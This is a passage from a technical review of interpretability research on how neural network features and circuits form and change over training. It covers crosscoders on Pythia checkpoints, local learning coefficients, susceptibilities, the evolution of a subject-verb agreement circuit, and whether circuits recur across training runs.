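The most direct test is to check the order in which the neuron's responses appear. If recursive generalisation is right, the "do it yourself" neuron should respond only to "iy" at one checkpoint, then also to "diy" at a later one, and only after that to the full phrase. An unrelated response that appeared without an intermediate step would count against it. Researchers could find when each response appeared by testing the neuron on the same texts at every checkpoint, or by training sparse autoencoders on successive checkpoints.

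In the toy network, one can use the random starting weights to predict which features will probably come to share a neuron incidentally. This is much harder in the deeper layers of a real network, where the features that feed into a neuron don't exist before training. Repeating the run with new starting weights is more practical, but changed pairings would be consistent with both incidental sharing and superposition. Adding neurons helps to distinguish the two, because superposition should mostly disappear once there is room for every feature, while incidental pairings decline only slowly.

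Gradient descent gives some reason to expect a neuron to start responding to inputs related to those it already responds to. A ReLU neuron receives no update from an input on which its activation is zero, so only inputs that already activate it can train it directly. Inputs that resemble its current pattern are more likely to activate it. But an unrelated input that happens to activate the neuron weakly can also train it, so this doesn't exclude the other explanations.

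Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training, as in the "iy" example, and says that recursive generalisation holds up in every case he has seen. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and reports that they were "overgrowing locally into reasonable, adjacent territory". These observations support recursive generalisation, but he judged for himself which responses were related, so Nanda's objection to a loose standard applies to them too.

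A stricter test would be to show people pairs of responses, without saying which pairs share a neuron, and ask them to rate how related each pair is. If recursive generalisation is right, people should rate each new response as more related to the neuron's earlier responses than to those of a randomly chosen neuron in the same layer.

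## How can features and circuits be followed through training?

Researchers can follow a known circuit through training by repeating the same ablations at every checkpoint. Following features that nobody has identified yet is harder. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint produces a separate list of features, and feature 40 in one list has no particular relation to feature 40 in the next. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single list for all the checkpoints. Methods based on singular learning theory measure how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, without using a list of features.

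### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for several checkpoints at once. Researchers run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations at one layer. For each token, let *a*ₜ be the activation vector at checkpoint *t*. The crosscoder first combines these vectors into one shared code:

*f* = σ(Σₜ *E*ₜ*a*ₜ + *b*)

Here *f* is a long list with one number per feature, most of them zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix *E*ₜ, *b* is a list of offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU. The crosscoder then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from the shared code, using a separate decoder matrix *D*ₜ and offsets *d*ₜ:

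*â*ₜ = *D*ₜ*f* + *d*ₜ

In its simplest form, the training loss is

Σₜ ‖*a*ₜ − *â*ₜ‖² + α Σₜ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*D*ₜᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, *D*ₜᵢ is feature *i*'s decoder vector at checkpoint *t*, and its length is the decoder norm. This term favours codes with few active features, and α sets its strength. Without the decoder norm, training could shrink the penalty by making every *f*ᵢ tiny and the decoder vectors very long.

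Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on some token, and the model developed it between steps 512 and 10,000. At step 10,000, a decoder norm of 1.5 adds a vector of length 3 to the reconstruction, which matches a component of the model's activations. The activations at step 512 have no such component, so a decoder norm of 0.5 there would add a spurious vector of length 1. This would raise the penalty by α and, if the reconstruction were otherwise perfect, the squared error by 1. Training therefore pushes the norm at step 512 towards zero, so the decoder norms indicate when the feature exists.

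*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers that each used one checkpoint's activations to predict whether a feature was active. The probes made smaller errors where the decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.867. But the correct answers came from the crosscoder, so this test can't reveal features that the crosscoder missed.

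### When features appear in Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of each model's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Their largest crosscoders had 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one.

Some features were already present in the random initial network. Their decoder norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly declined. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens. Some grew abruptly and others gradually. Most features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier direction, and then rotated slowly.

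Most features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in 66% of all checkpoints.

More complex features tended to peak later in training, but the relation was weak. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the correlation between this rating and the step at which a feature peaked was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

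Specific kinds of feature appeared in a clearer order. In the larger model, features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which activate on the second "Harry" in "Harry Potter ... Harry" and help predict "Potter", appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the induction circuit's dependence on previous-token heads.

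The timing is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Step 10,000 corresponds to 21 billion tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion. The later date doesn't show that the circuit itself formed late, because Ge and colleagues looked for directions in one middle layer that passed a rule-based test, while Olsson and colleagues measured attention heads.

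Ge and colleagues also used attribution to find which features contribute to particular tasks. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are" rather than "is", a model has to identify "teachers" as plural and as the subject, despite the intervening phrase "near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features for the end of the intervening phrase appeared later. The features that contributed most changed over training. Removing a few dozen of the top features was enough to disrupt the task.

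### Word statistics first, then features

The training loss falls steeply before step 1,000, when few new features have formed. Ge and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two phases. In the statistical learning phase, the model learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow it. Its predictions quickly approach these frequencies, and its loss nears the minimum that such statistics allow. In the feature learning phase, sparse features form in superposition and lower the loss further.

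Ge and colleagues also estimated how many dimensions the features occupied. A feature perpendicular to all the others counts as one dimension, and two equally strong features pointing in opposite directions count as half a dimension each. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. They suggest that the initial features become compressed as new ones form.

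The turning point also appeared in two more Pythia runs with different random seeds and in a GPT-2 model. Using half as many checkpoints gave nearly the same trends. The public checkpoints for BLOOM and OLMo start too late to test for the turning point. In the first two layers of the smaller Pythia model, most features existed from the start, so the account fits the middle layers better.

A crosscoder can also show changes that did not happen in the model. In one case, three features all activated on long passages of repeated text, but each existed during a different period of training. The model may have had a single feature whose activity changed slightly over time, rather than several that replaced one another. The number of such fragments increased with the size of the crosscoder, so it partly reflects the researchers' choice of size. But smaller crosscoders reconstruct the activations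 less accurately, so they miss more of what the model represents.

### When a feature starts to matter

A feature can exist without affecting a task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured when features became important for grammar. For each feature, they estimated its indirect effect, which is how much removing it would shift the log-probabilities from the correct word towards a wrong one. Their measure, the relative indirect effect or RelIE, is

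RelIE at checkpoint *c* = |IE at *c*| / (sum of |IE| over all the checkpoints)

If removing a feature has effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at three checkpoints, its RelIE values are 10%, 10% and 80%. RelIE doesn't depend on the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same score for both. It also doesn't measure the overall size of the effect, so Bayazit and colleagues first selected the features with the largest effects.

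They trained crosscoders on groups of two or three checkpoints from versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about 1 billion parameters. Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, a period that includes the turning point at 2.1 billion. Some of its features had these RelIE values:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
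|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

During training, detectors for grammatical categories tended to replace detectors for particular word fragments. This continued after accuracy had levelled off, so how a model does a task can change even when its benchmark score doesn't. In the multilingual model BLOOM, some early features responded to only one language, and later in training more of the important features were shared between languages. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of these features than the languages written in Latin script did.

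These results depend on the choice of checkpoints. The Pythia comparison would miss a feature that appeared and disappeared between 4 and 286 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints at which accuracy or internal activations changed markedly, which makes the crosscoder more likely to find differences. They also estimated the indirect effects from gradients, so actually removing the features might not have those effects.

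### A dictionary from the finished model

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and applied it unchanged to 25 checkpoints. The inputs were exam questions in subjects such as physics, law and history.

Fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose in bursts, fell 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and then rose 56 points by step 40,000. It ended above 99%. Sawmya and colleagues suggest the dip could reflect the features reorganising or a period of less effective training.

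These dates are much later than those from the crosscoders, and the method may explain much of the difference. An autoencoder trained on the final model can only find features that exist at the end, so it's unsurprising that nearly all of them are active there. It may also miss a feature earlier in training if the feature's direction was different then, and the crosscoder results suggest that feature directions rotate.

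The autoencoder also allowed only one active feature per question, so if very few features are active across thousands of questions, nearly all the questions must be activating the same few. That could mean the early model lacked the concepts, or just that its activations were too different from the final model's for the autoencoder to separate them.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same output. Its main quantity for a trained network is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which indicates how many directions in weight space matter near the current solution.

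Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the solution. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The exact formula can also include a logarithmic factor.)

Suppose a network has two weights, measured from their values at the solution, and the loss rises as *w*₁² while *w*₂ has no effect. The loss stays within ε when *w*₁ is between −√ε and √ε, so the volume of this region is proportional to ε^½ and the LLC is ½. If the loss rises as *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region is a circle of area πε, so the LLC is 1. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½, and a direction with no effect adds 0. A flatter direction, in which the loss rises as *w*⁴, adds ¼. Doubling the LLC gives an effective number of directions that affect the loss.

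*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calculated the LLC for a version of the toy superposition network described earlier, with six features, two hidden dimensions, and 18 weights and offsets in total. When the six features form a hexagon, the LLC is 8.5, so 17 directions matter. The remaining direction rotates all the features together. When only five features form a pentagon, the LLC is 7, because the two weights and one offset for the missing feature also no longer matter.

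Nobody can calculate the LLC exactly for a transformer, so researchers estimate it by adding noise to the weights:

λ̂ = *n*β (average loss of nearby samples − loss at *w*₀)

Here *w*₀ is the checkpoint's weight vector, and the procedure samples nearby weights *w* with a probability proportional to

exp(−*n*βℓ(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*₀‖²)

where ℓ is the loss, *n* is the number of examples, β controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses, and γ keeps the samples near *w*₀. In practice, the samples come from gradient descent with random noise added at each step. For a single direction in which the loss rises as *kw*², and with γ at zero, the average rise in loss is 1/(2*n*β). Multiplying by *n*β gives ½, as it should.

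The estimate depends on these settings. If γ is 2*n*β*k* in the same example, the samples stay so close to the solution that the estimate falls to ¼. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) points out that if γ is too small, the samples can include other nearby minima. The theory applies only to minima of the loss, but researchers use the estimator at checkpoints where the weights are still changing.

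### Developmental stages in a small transformer

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLP neurons. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

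| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common phrases and starts to use token positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads develop, and the LLC falls |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning develop |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

This sequence resembles the two phases in Pythia, with simple word statistics coming first. During the second stage, the heads that would become the previous-token and induction heads also began to share directions in the residual stream, before the finished circuit appeared in their attention patterns.

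Unlike Nanda and colleagues' progress measures for modular addition, tracking the local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't require knowledge of the finished circuit. But the LLC curve only shows that something changed, so researchers still have to find out what. Small changes may also not produce a separate stage.

The reason for using the LLC comes from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to all possible weight settings. With *n* examples, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

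*n* × loss + λ ln *n*

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.51 and an LLC of 10, while another has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 20. The formula favours the simpler solution up to about 9,100 examples and the more accurate one beyond that. Such a switch would look like a sudden change in the model.

However, gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues can't fully explain the stages in which the LLC falls. They also haven't shown that changes in the LLC cause changes in the model. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have so far only matched LLC changes to known events after training, and haven't used them to predict a transition.

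### One attention head at a time

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied the estimator to one head at a time, keeping all other weights fixed. In the same 3-million-parameter model, the curves for different heads began alike and then diverged. Grouping the heads by the shape of their curves gave the same groups as classifying them by function.

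In the second layer, heads with a low LLC tended to carry out simple procedures such as induction, while those with a high LLC memorised many common token sequences. This makes sense if the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a head's weights.

The researchers also changed the text used to measure the loss. The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a higher LLC on code. Ablation then showed that this head contributed more to repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

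Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that the LLC values for transformers are accurate, because the true values are unknown. They expect the ranking of the heads by LLC to be correct even if the individual values aren't.

### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a small change in the training data would affect one component of a model. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced this use of the term in *Structural Inference*. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

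Suppose a fraction *h* of the training data comes from a new source, such as legal text. For a given head, let φ be the rise in the model's loss when only that head's weights vary. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/*n*β) × (rate of change of the average φ with *h*, at *h* = 0)

Researchers can estimate this without retraining the model because it equals −Cov(φ, Δ*L*), where Δ*L* is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data, and the covariance is taken across randomly sampled weights. The estimate uses the same kind of noisy samples as the LLC, so it has similar sampling errors.

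Each head has a separate susceptibility for each token in the data. If changes to a head's weights that raise the model's overall loss also tend to make "Potter" less likely, the head probably helps predict "Potter", and the susceptibility is negative. A positive value suggests that the head works against that prediction. This interpretation of the signs applies after subtracting the head's average susceptibility over all tokens.

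Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for every head on many tokens and applied principal component analysis to the results. This separated the induction heads from those that had memorised token sequences. The separation rests on small differences, because a single component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped tokens by their susceptibilities at successive points in training. The induction circuit appeared as a thickening of the map. The researchers also found a "spacing fin", a group of tokens that led them to a previously unknown structure for counting spaces and line breaks. The maps developed similarly in runs with different random seeds.

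*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. Half of the groups matched sparse-autoencoder features from a 70-million-parameter version. Because the two methods are very different, this agreement makes it less likely that those features are artifacts of either method. It doesn't explain the other half, and nobody had yet demonstrated the susceptibility method on a frontier model.

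### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how data change a model's structure, researchers could use them in reverse to choose data that would produce a desired structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the prediction as *d*μ = χ *dh*, where *dh* lists small changes to the data and *d*μ lists the resulting changes in the measures of structure. They then solve for the smallest change in the data:

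*dh* = χ⁺ *d*μ

where χ⁺ is a generalised inverse of the matrix χ. Suppose increasing data type 1 by one unit raises measure A by 2, and increasing data type 2 by one unit raises measure B by 0.5. To raise B by 1 without affecting A, the formula adds two units of type 2. If no available data affect a measure, the method can't change it.

Wang and Murfet tested this on the induction circuit by changing how much certain tokens counted in the training loss. They chose the tokens using the component of the susceptibilities associated with induction, and trained four models with each setting. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them two or four times the usual weight made the heads form earlier and more strongly. Models trained with the usual weight typically had one induction head, while those trained with four times that weight often had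 three.

This result is unsurprising even without the formula, because a circuit is unlikely to form if the loss ignores the tokens it helps predict. The experiment is mainly evidence that susceptibilities identify the right tokens.

Another experiment trained small transformers to classify sequences of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data contained no sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets.

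According to the theory, training should favour the algorithm with the lower LLC if both have the same loss. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should raise the LLC of one algorithm more than the other. They then trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on the missing kind of sequence, which only models that check the nesting classify correctly.

| Added examples | Intended effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Average test accuracy |
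|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 31.0% |
| Almost nested | Make counting more likely | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
| Almost equal in number | Make nesting more likely | Fell for both, most for nesting | 49.7% |

Both interventions moved the models in the intended direction, even though the added examples had the same correct label under both algorithms. But the "almost equal" examples, which were supposed to raise the LLC for counting, lowered the LLC for both algorithms. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes very small changes. The method also assumes that gradient descent favours the same solutions as Bayesian inference, which they describe as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence.

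## Does a circuit stay the same after it forms, and does another run form the same one?

A model can keep doing a task equally well while the heads and neurons involved change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found this in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters by tracing the circuits for four simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, across training. Once the overall algorithm had formed, it stayed the same, but the heads that carried out a step could change, and the circuits grew and shrank considerably.

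They treated each MLP layer as a single component, so they couldn't see changes among the neurons inside it.

### An agreement circuit in Pythia

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces subject–verb agreement to individual neurons. The study covers the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, each with a different random seed. The models had to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

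Up to step 512, every model ranked the singular verb above the plural regardless of the subject, so accuracy was below 2%. By step 2,000 of 143,000, accuracy had reached 99.0% in the larger model and a median of 96.9% in the smaller ones. By the end of training, it had fallen slightly, to 94.8% and 91.7%.

To find the responsible components, Yao and colleagues used the agreement gap, *G*. This is the average natural logarithm of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. At the end of training the larger model had a gap of 3.48, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. They then measured two things about a component or group of components:

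necessity = (*G* − *G*_ablated) / *G*

sufficiency = (*G* − *G*_patched) / (*G* − *G*_other)

*G*_ablated is the gap after replacing the component's activity with its average. *G*_patched is the gap after replacing it with the activity from the other sentence in the pair, such as the plural one. *G*_other is the gap when the model runs on that other sentence with nothing replaced. *G*_other uses the same two verbs in the same order, so it is negative.

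For example, ablating the larger model's final circuit lowered the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Patching it took the gap to −2.29, compared with −3.48 for the other sentence, a sufficiency of 83%. Sufficient here means that a component can switch the verb when it receives the other grammatical number. Many researchers instead use the word for a circuit that can do the task with the rest of the network removed, which this measure doesn't test.

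### Fewer neurons and a different head

The table follows the circuit in the 1-billion-parameter model. The second column gives how many top-ranked neurons at the subject noun are needed to reach 50% on both measures. The other columns give the lower of the two measures for each of the three main heads.

| Training step | Neurons needed | Last layer, head 7 | Last layer, head 2 | Two layers earlier, head 7 |
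|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | 3.5% or less |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Most of the change came after the model had learned the task. The rise from 21 to 41 neurons may mean little, because Yao and colleagues tested only neuron counts that were powers of two and interpolated between them. The result also depends on the threshold. With 70% instead of 50%, the number of neurons rose again at the final checkpoint.

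Most of the remaining neurons had been in the earlier, larger set. All 21 at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. But where they sent their information changed during training. Yao and colleagues patched each neuron twice, the second time blocking the change from passing through a particular head. Any effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head. Early in training, the neurons worked mainly through head 7 in the last layer. Later, many used both that head and the new one, and by the end most used the new one.

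Yao and colleagues don't know why this happens. They suggest that the early circuit arises by chance from features that are already useful, then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. The new head also has two layers of neurons after it to process the information it moves, which could be an advantage. But this can't explain every change, because the leading head changed in six of the ten smaller models and moved to an earlier layer in only three of those six.

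As in grokking, a smaller circuit replaces a larger one after accuracy has levelled off. However, these models could already handle new sentences before the circuit shrank.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues built a smaller circuit by hand for the final checkpoint of the larger model, starting with 21 promising neurons and removing the three that mattered least. Ten of the remaining 18 act at the subject noun, where they respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other kinds of word. The new head carries the noun's number to the position just before the verb, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Three of these favour the right verb, and ablating the five that oppose it increases the agreement gap by about 25%.

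This circuit is nearly as effective as one that has the same head and every neuron in the relevant layers and positions, which scored 83% for necessity and 88% for sufficiency. Within the head, almost all the information travels along one direction.

The circuit also worked for sentences with relative clauses, such as "The guard that liked the doctor", and for 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia. It did much worse when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where its sufficiency fell to 42%.

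The circuit is only part of the model's mechanism for agreement. Head 2 in the last layer and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the information. Yao and colleagues left out the first MLP layer because ablating it at the subject noun damaged the predictions much more than ablating a later layer. They think the first layer may create the representation of number that the circuit passes on.

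### Two runs that lost their circuits

In all ten smaller models, the neuron count fell from several hundred at step 2,000 to between 9 and 58 at step 50,000. It then rose abruptly in two of them. Seed 3 went from 12 neurons to 30 by the end of training, and none of the 12 were among the 30. Seed 4 went from 35 to 255, and only one neuron was in both sets.

These two runs had spikes in their training loss, and the neuron counts jumped at the same points, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. Seed 3 kept its accuracy on agreement even though its neurons changed completely. Seed 4 lost much of its ability and had to relearn it, which left little time for the new circuit to shrink.

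Seed 3 therefore had at least two different sets of neurons that could support the task. Smaller increases occurred without such a disruption. In seed 2, the count rose from 23 to 48, and all 23 earlier neurons remained in the set.

### Turnover among induction heads

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that induction heads appear early but many don't last. Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on sequences of random tokens in which the pair A B occurred once and A appeared again later. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended from the second A to B at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical position.

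At least three heads qualified after about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, all within roughly the first 2% of training. The heads in OLMoE may have formed earlier, because its first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens.

Xu compared the first set of qualifying heads with the final set by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. These sets contain only a few heads, so one or two can change the result a lot. The overlap also falls when heads join the set and none leave, as happened in OLMo. A set that grows from one head to three in this way has an overlap of a third.

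In the other two models, some heads did lose the pattern. Early in training, the two strongest induction heads in OLMoE attended to B 165 and 156 times as strongly as to a typical position. By the end, the first attended to B only 3 times as strongly, and the second no more strongly than to a typical position.

Xu then ablated these heads to see whether they still contributed. In Pythia, the three that lost the pattern had become attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when they were induction heads, but made almost no difference at the end of training.

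The two strong heads in OLMoE instead came to attend to earlier copies of the current token. Ablating one of them still lowered performance by 3.1 points, far more than ablating random heads in the same layer did. Finding the earlier copy is the first step in the arrangement that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2, so a head can stop looking like an induction head and still help with induction.

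The artificial test may be a poor guide to how the models use induction on ordinary text late in training. At the end of training, the models predicted B correctly only 4–5% of the time. Pythia and OLMoE must have been at least twice as accurate when the heads formed, because ablation then lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Xu also had only one run of each model, and only OLMoE had heads that moved to the other role.

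### OLMo 2 and the final training stage

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether different examples of the same task use the same components. They examined ten checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which has 272 components, counting both attention heads and MLP layers. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution, then calculated what share of these were selected for at least 95% of the examples.

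This share was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and for the rest of the main training stage the share was between 0 and 26%.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that the agreement circuit became more concentrated. Yao and colleagues counted the neurons needed for a set of similar sentences, whereas Li and Subramani measured how much the selected heads and layers vary from one example to another. The high early values also can't reflect much skill, because accuracy on most of the tasks was then close to chance. The shared components may have been ones that nearly any input needs. Li and Subramani found that in finished models, circuits made of components as large as heads and layers overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks.

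The clearest result concerns indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Necessity has a different definition here. Li and Subramani measured accuracy after ablating the circuit and after ablating an equal number of random components of the same types, then divided the difference by the original accuracy.

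From 9 billion tokens to the end of OLMo 2's main training stage, the circuit's necessity was between 50 and 70%. The model then has a short final stage on selected data with a falling learning rate. Two versions of this stage were run, each with about 51 billion tokens, compared with about 4 trillion in the main stage. After either version, the circuit's necessity was 9–13%.

Other components may have learned to do the task. Or different examples may have come to use different components, leaving fewer in the shared circuit. With the 10% selection, the share of components used in nearly every example fell from about 19–26% to 7% on this task, and ablating a smaller circuit naturally does less damage. The checkpoints aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

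### What fine-tuning changes

Further training can also leave a circuit largely intact. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues compared how well the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and versions fine-tuned on other data, including arithmetic, kept track of which object was in which box. Mostly the same circuit did this in every version, and the fine-tuned models did it better because parts of that circuit worked better.

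Changing the training objective can have a much larger effect. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two 7-billion-parameter models that developers had retrained to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. For each of four tasks, they compared the 1,000 connections with the highest attribution before retraining with those after it. The number of shared connections ranged from about 450 (an overlap of 0.29) to about 16 (0.008).

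The overlap was lowest for a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The important components for this puzzle also moved much closer to the input, from an average of about layer 17 to layer 5, while those for indirect object identification moved slightly later. Kong and colleagues conclude that the change depends on whether the answer follows from the preceding text alone. The positions of the components fit this conclusion better than the overlaps do. In one model, a task that required text on both sides had an overlap of 0.225, higher than the 0.193 for indirect object identification. The retraining also changed the data, so the new objective may not explain all of the differences.

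### Lottery tickets and the choice of winner

A new training run usually has different initial weights and sees the data in a different order. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2019) tested how much the initial weights matter. They trained a network, removed the smallest weights, returned the others to their initial values and trained the smaller network again. Repeating this ten times, with 20% of the remaining weights removed each time, leaves about 11% of the original weights.

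Some of these small networks learned at least as quickly as the full network and matched its accuracy. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but gave them new random weights, the networks did worse. A "winning ticket" is therefore a set of connections with suitable initial weights. The hypothesis is that a large, randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork like this that can match the full network when trained alone.

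The original method worked on small image classifiers but not reliably on larger ones. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) solved this by rewinding, or returning the remaining weights to their values from a point between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training. This worked for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even with 80% of the weights removed.

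*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), by the same group, investigated the reason. The group copied a partly trained network, trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders, and blended their final weights in various proportions. If they made the copies too early in training, the blends were much less accurate than either trained copy. After a certain point, the blends were about as accurate as the trained copies, so the order of the data no longer led to separate solutions. ResNet-20 reached this point after about 3% of training on small photographs, and ResNet-50 after about 20% on ImageNet. The pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when their own copies could also be blended with little loss of accuracy.

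In small networks, then, the initial weights can largely determine which subnetwork will succeed, while in larger ones early training also matters. This fits the race between pathways, in which a small early lead can grow. It also fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the induction head that formed fastest when trained alone became the strongest in the full network.

A circuit can change even when the solution is stable. Blending the weights of two networks can give a low loss even if some of their heads have different functions. In Pythia 1B, the leading agreement head changed between steps 8,000 and 18,000, or 6–13% of the way through training. Researchers could test whether the new leading head was already determined by step 2,000 by training several copies from that step with the data in different orders and checking whether the same head took over each time.

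### Neurons and algorithms across runs

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, an idea known as universality. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this for single neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, comparing neurons' activity on 100 million tokens of text across five training runs with different seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently had a counterpart in the other runs that was active on the same inputs. Many of these had a clear function, such as responding to a particular letter or the previous token.

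The runs may share more than 1–5% of their features. One run may represent a feature with a single neuron while another uses a combination of several, and comparing neurons one by one would miss that match.

Networks trained on the same task can also learn different versions of an algorithm. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied did modular addition by turning numbers into rotations, but not always at the same frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended this work to other mathematical operations. All the networks used circuits from one family, but which of those circuits they learned, and in what order, varied from run to run.

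Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that modest changes to the architecture or the initial weights could lead a network to learn a different algorithm for modular addition. The "clock" algorithm adds the two numbers' angles, while the "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between their points on the circle. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the points are at 318.6° and 159.3°, so the midpoint is in the direction of 238.9°. Doubling that angle gives the direction for 37, the correct answer, just as adding the two angles does.

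The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the numbers. Here the points are almost opposite each other, so the distance is only 0.18 on a circle of radius 1 and the signal is weak. At twice the frequency, the distance is 0.94. A network using this method therefore needs several frequencies, so that pairs with a weak signal at one frequency have a stronger signal at another. Two networks can both get every answer right and represent numbers as points on circles, but use different algorithms.

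### Comparing runs of a language model

In all ten smaller Pythia models, the leading head of the agreement circuit was in the last third of the network at the end of training, on average 83% of the way through the 24 layers. In Pythia 1B it was 81% of the way through. Layers can be compared across runs in this way, but head 7 in one run has no special relation to head 7 in another, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training.

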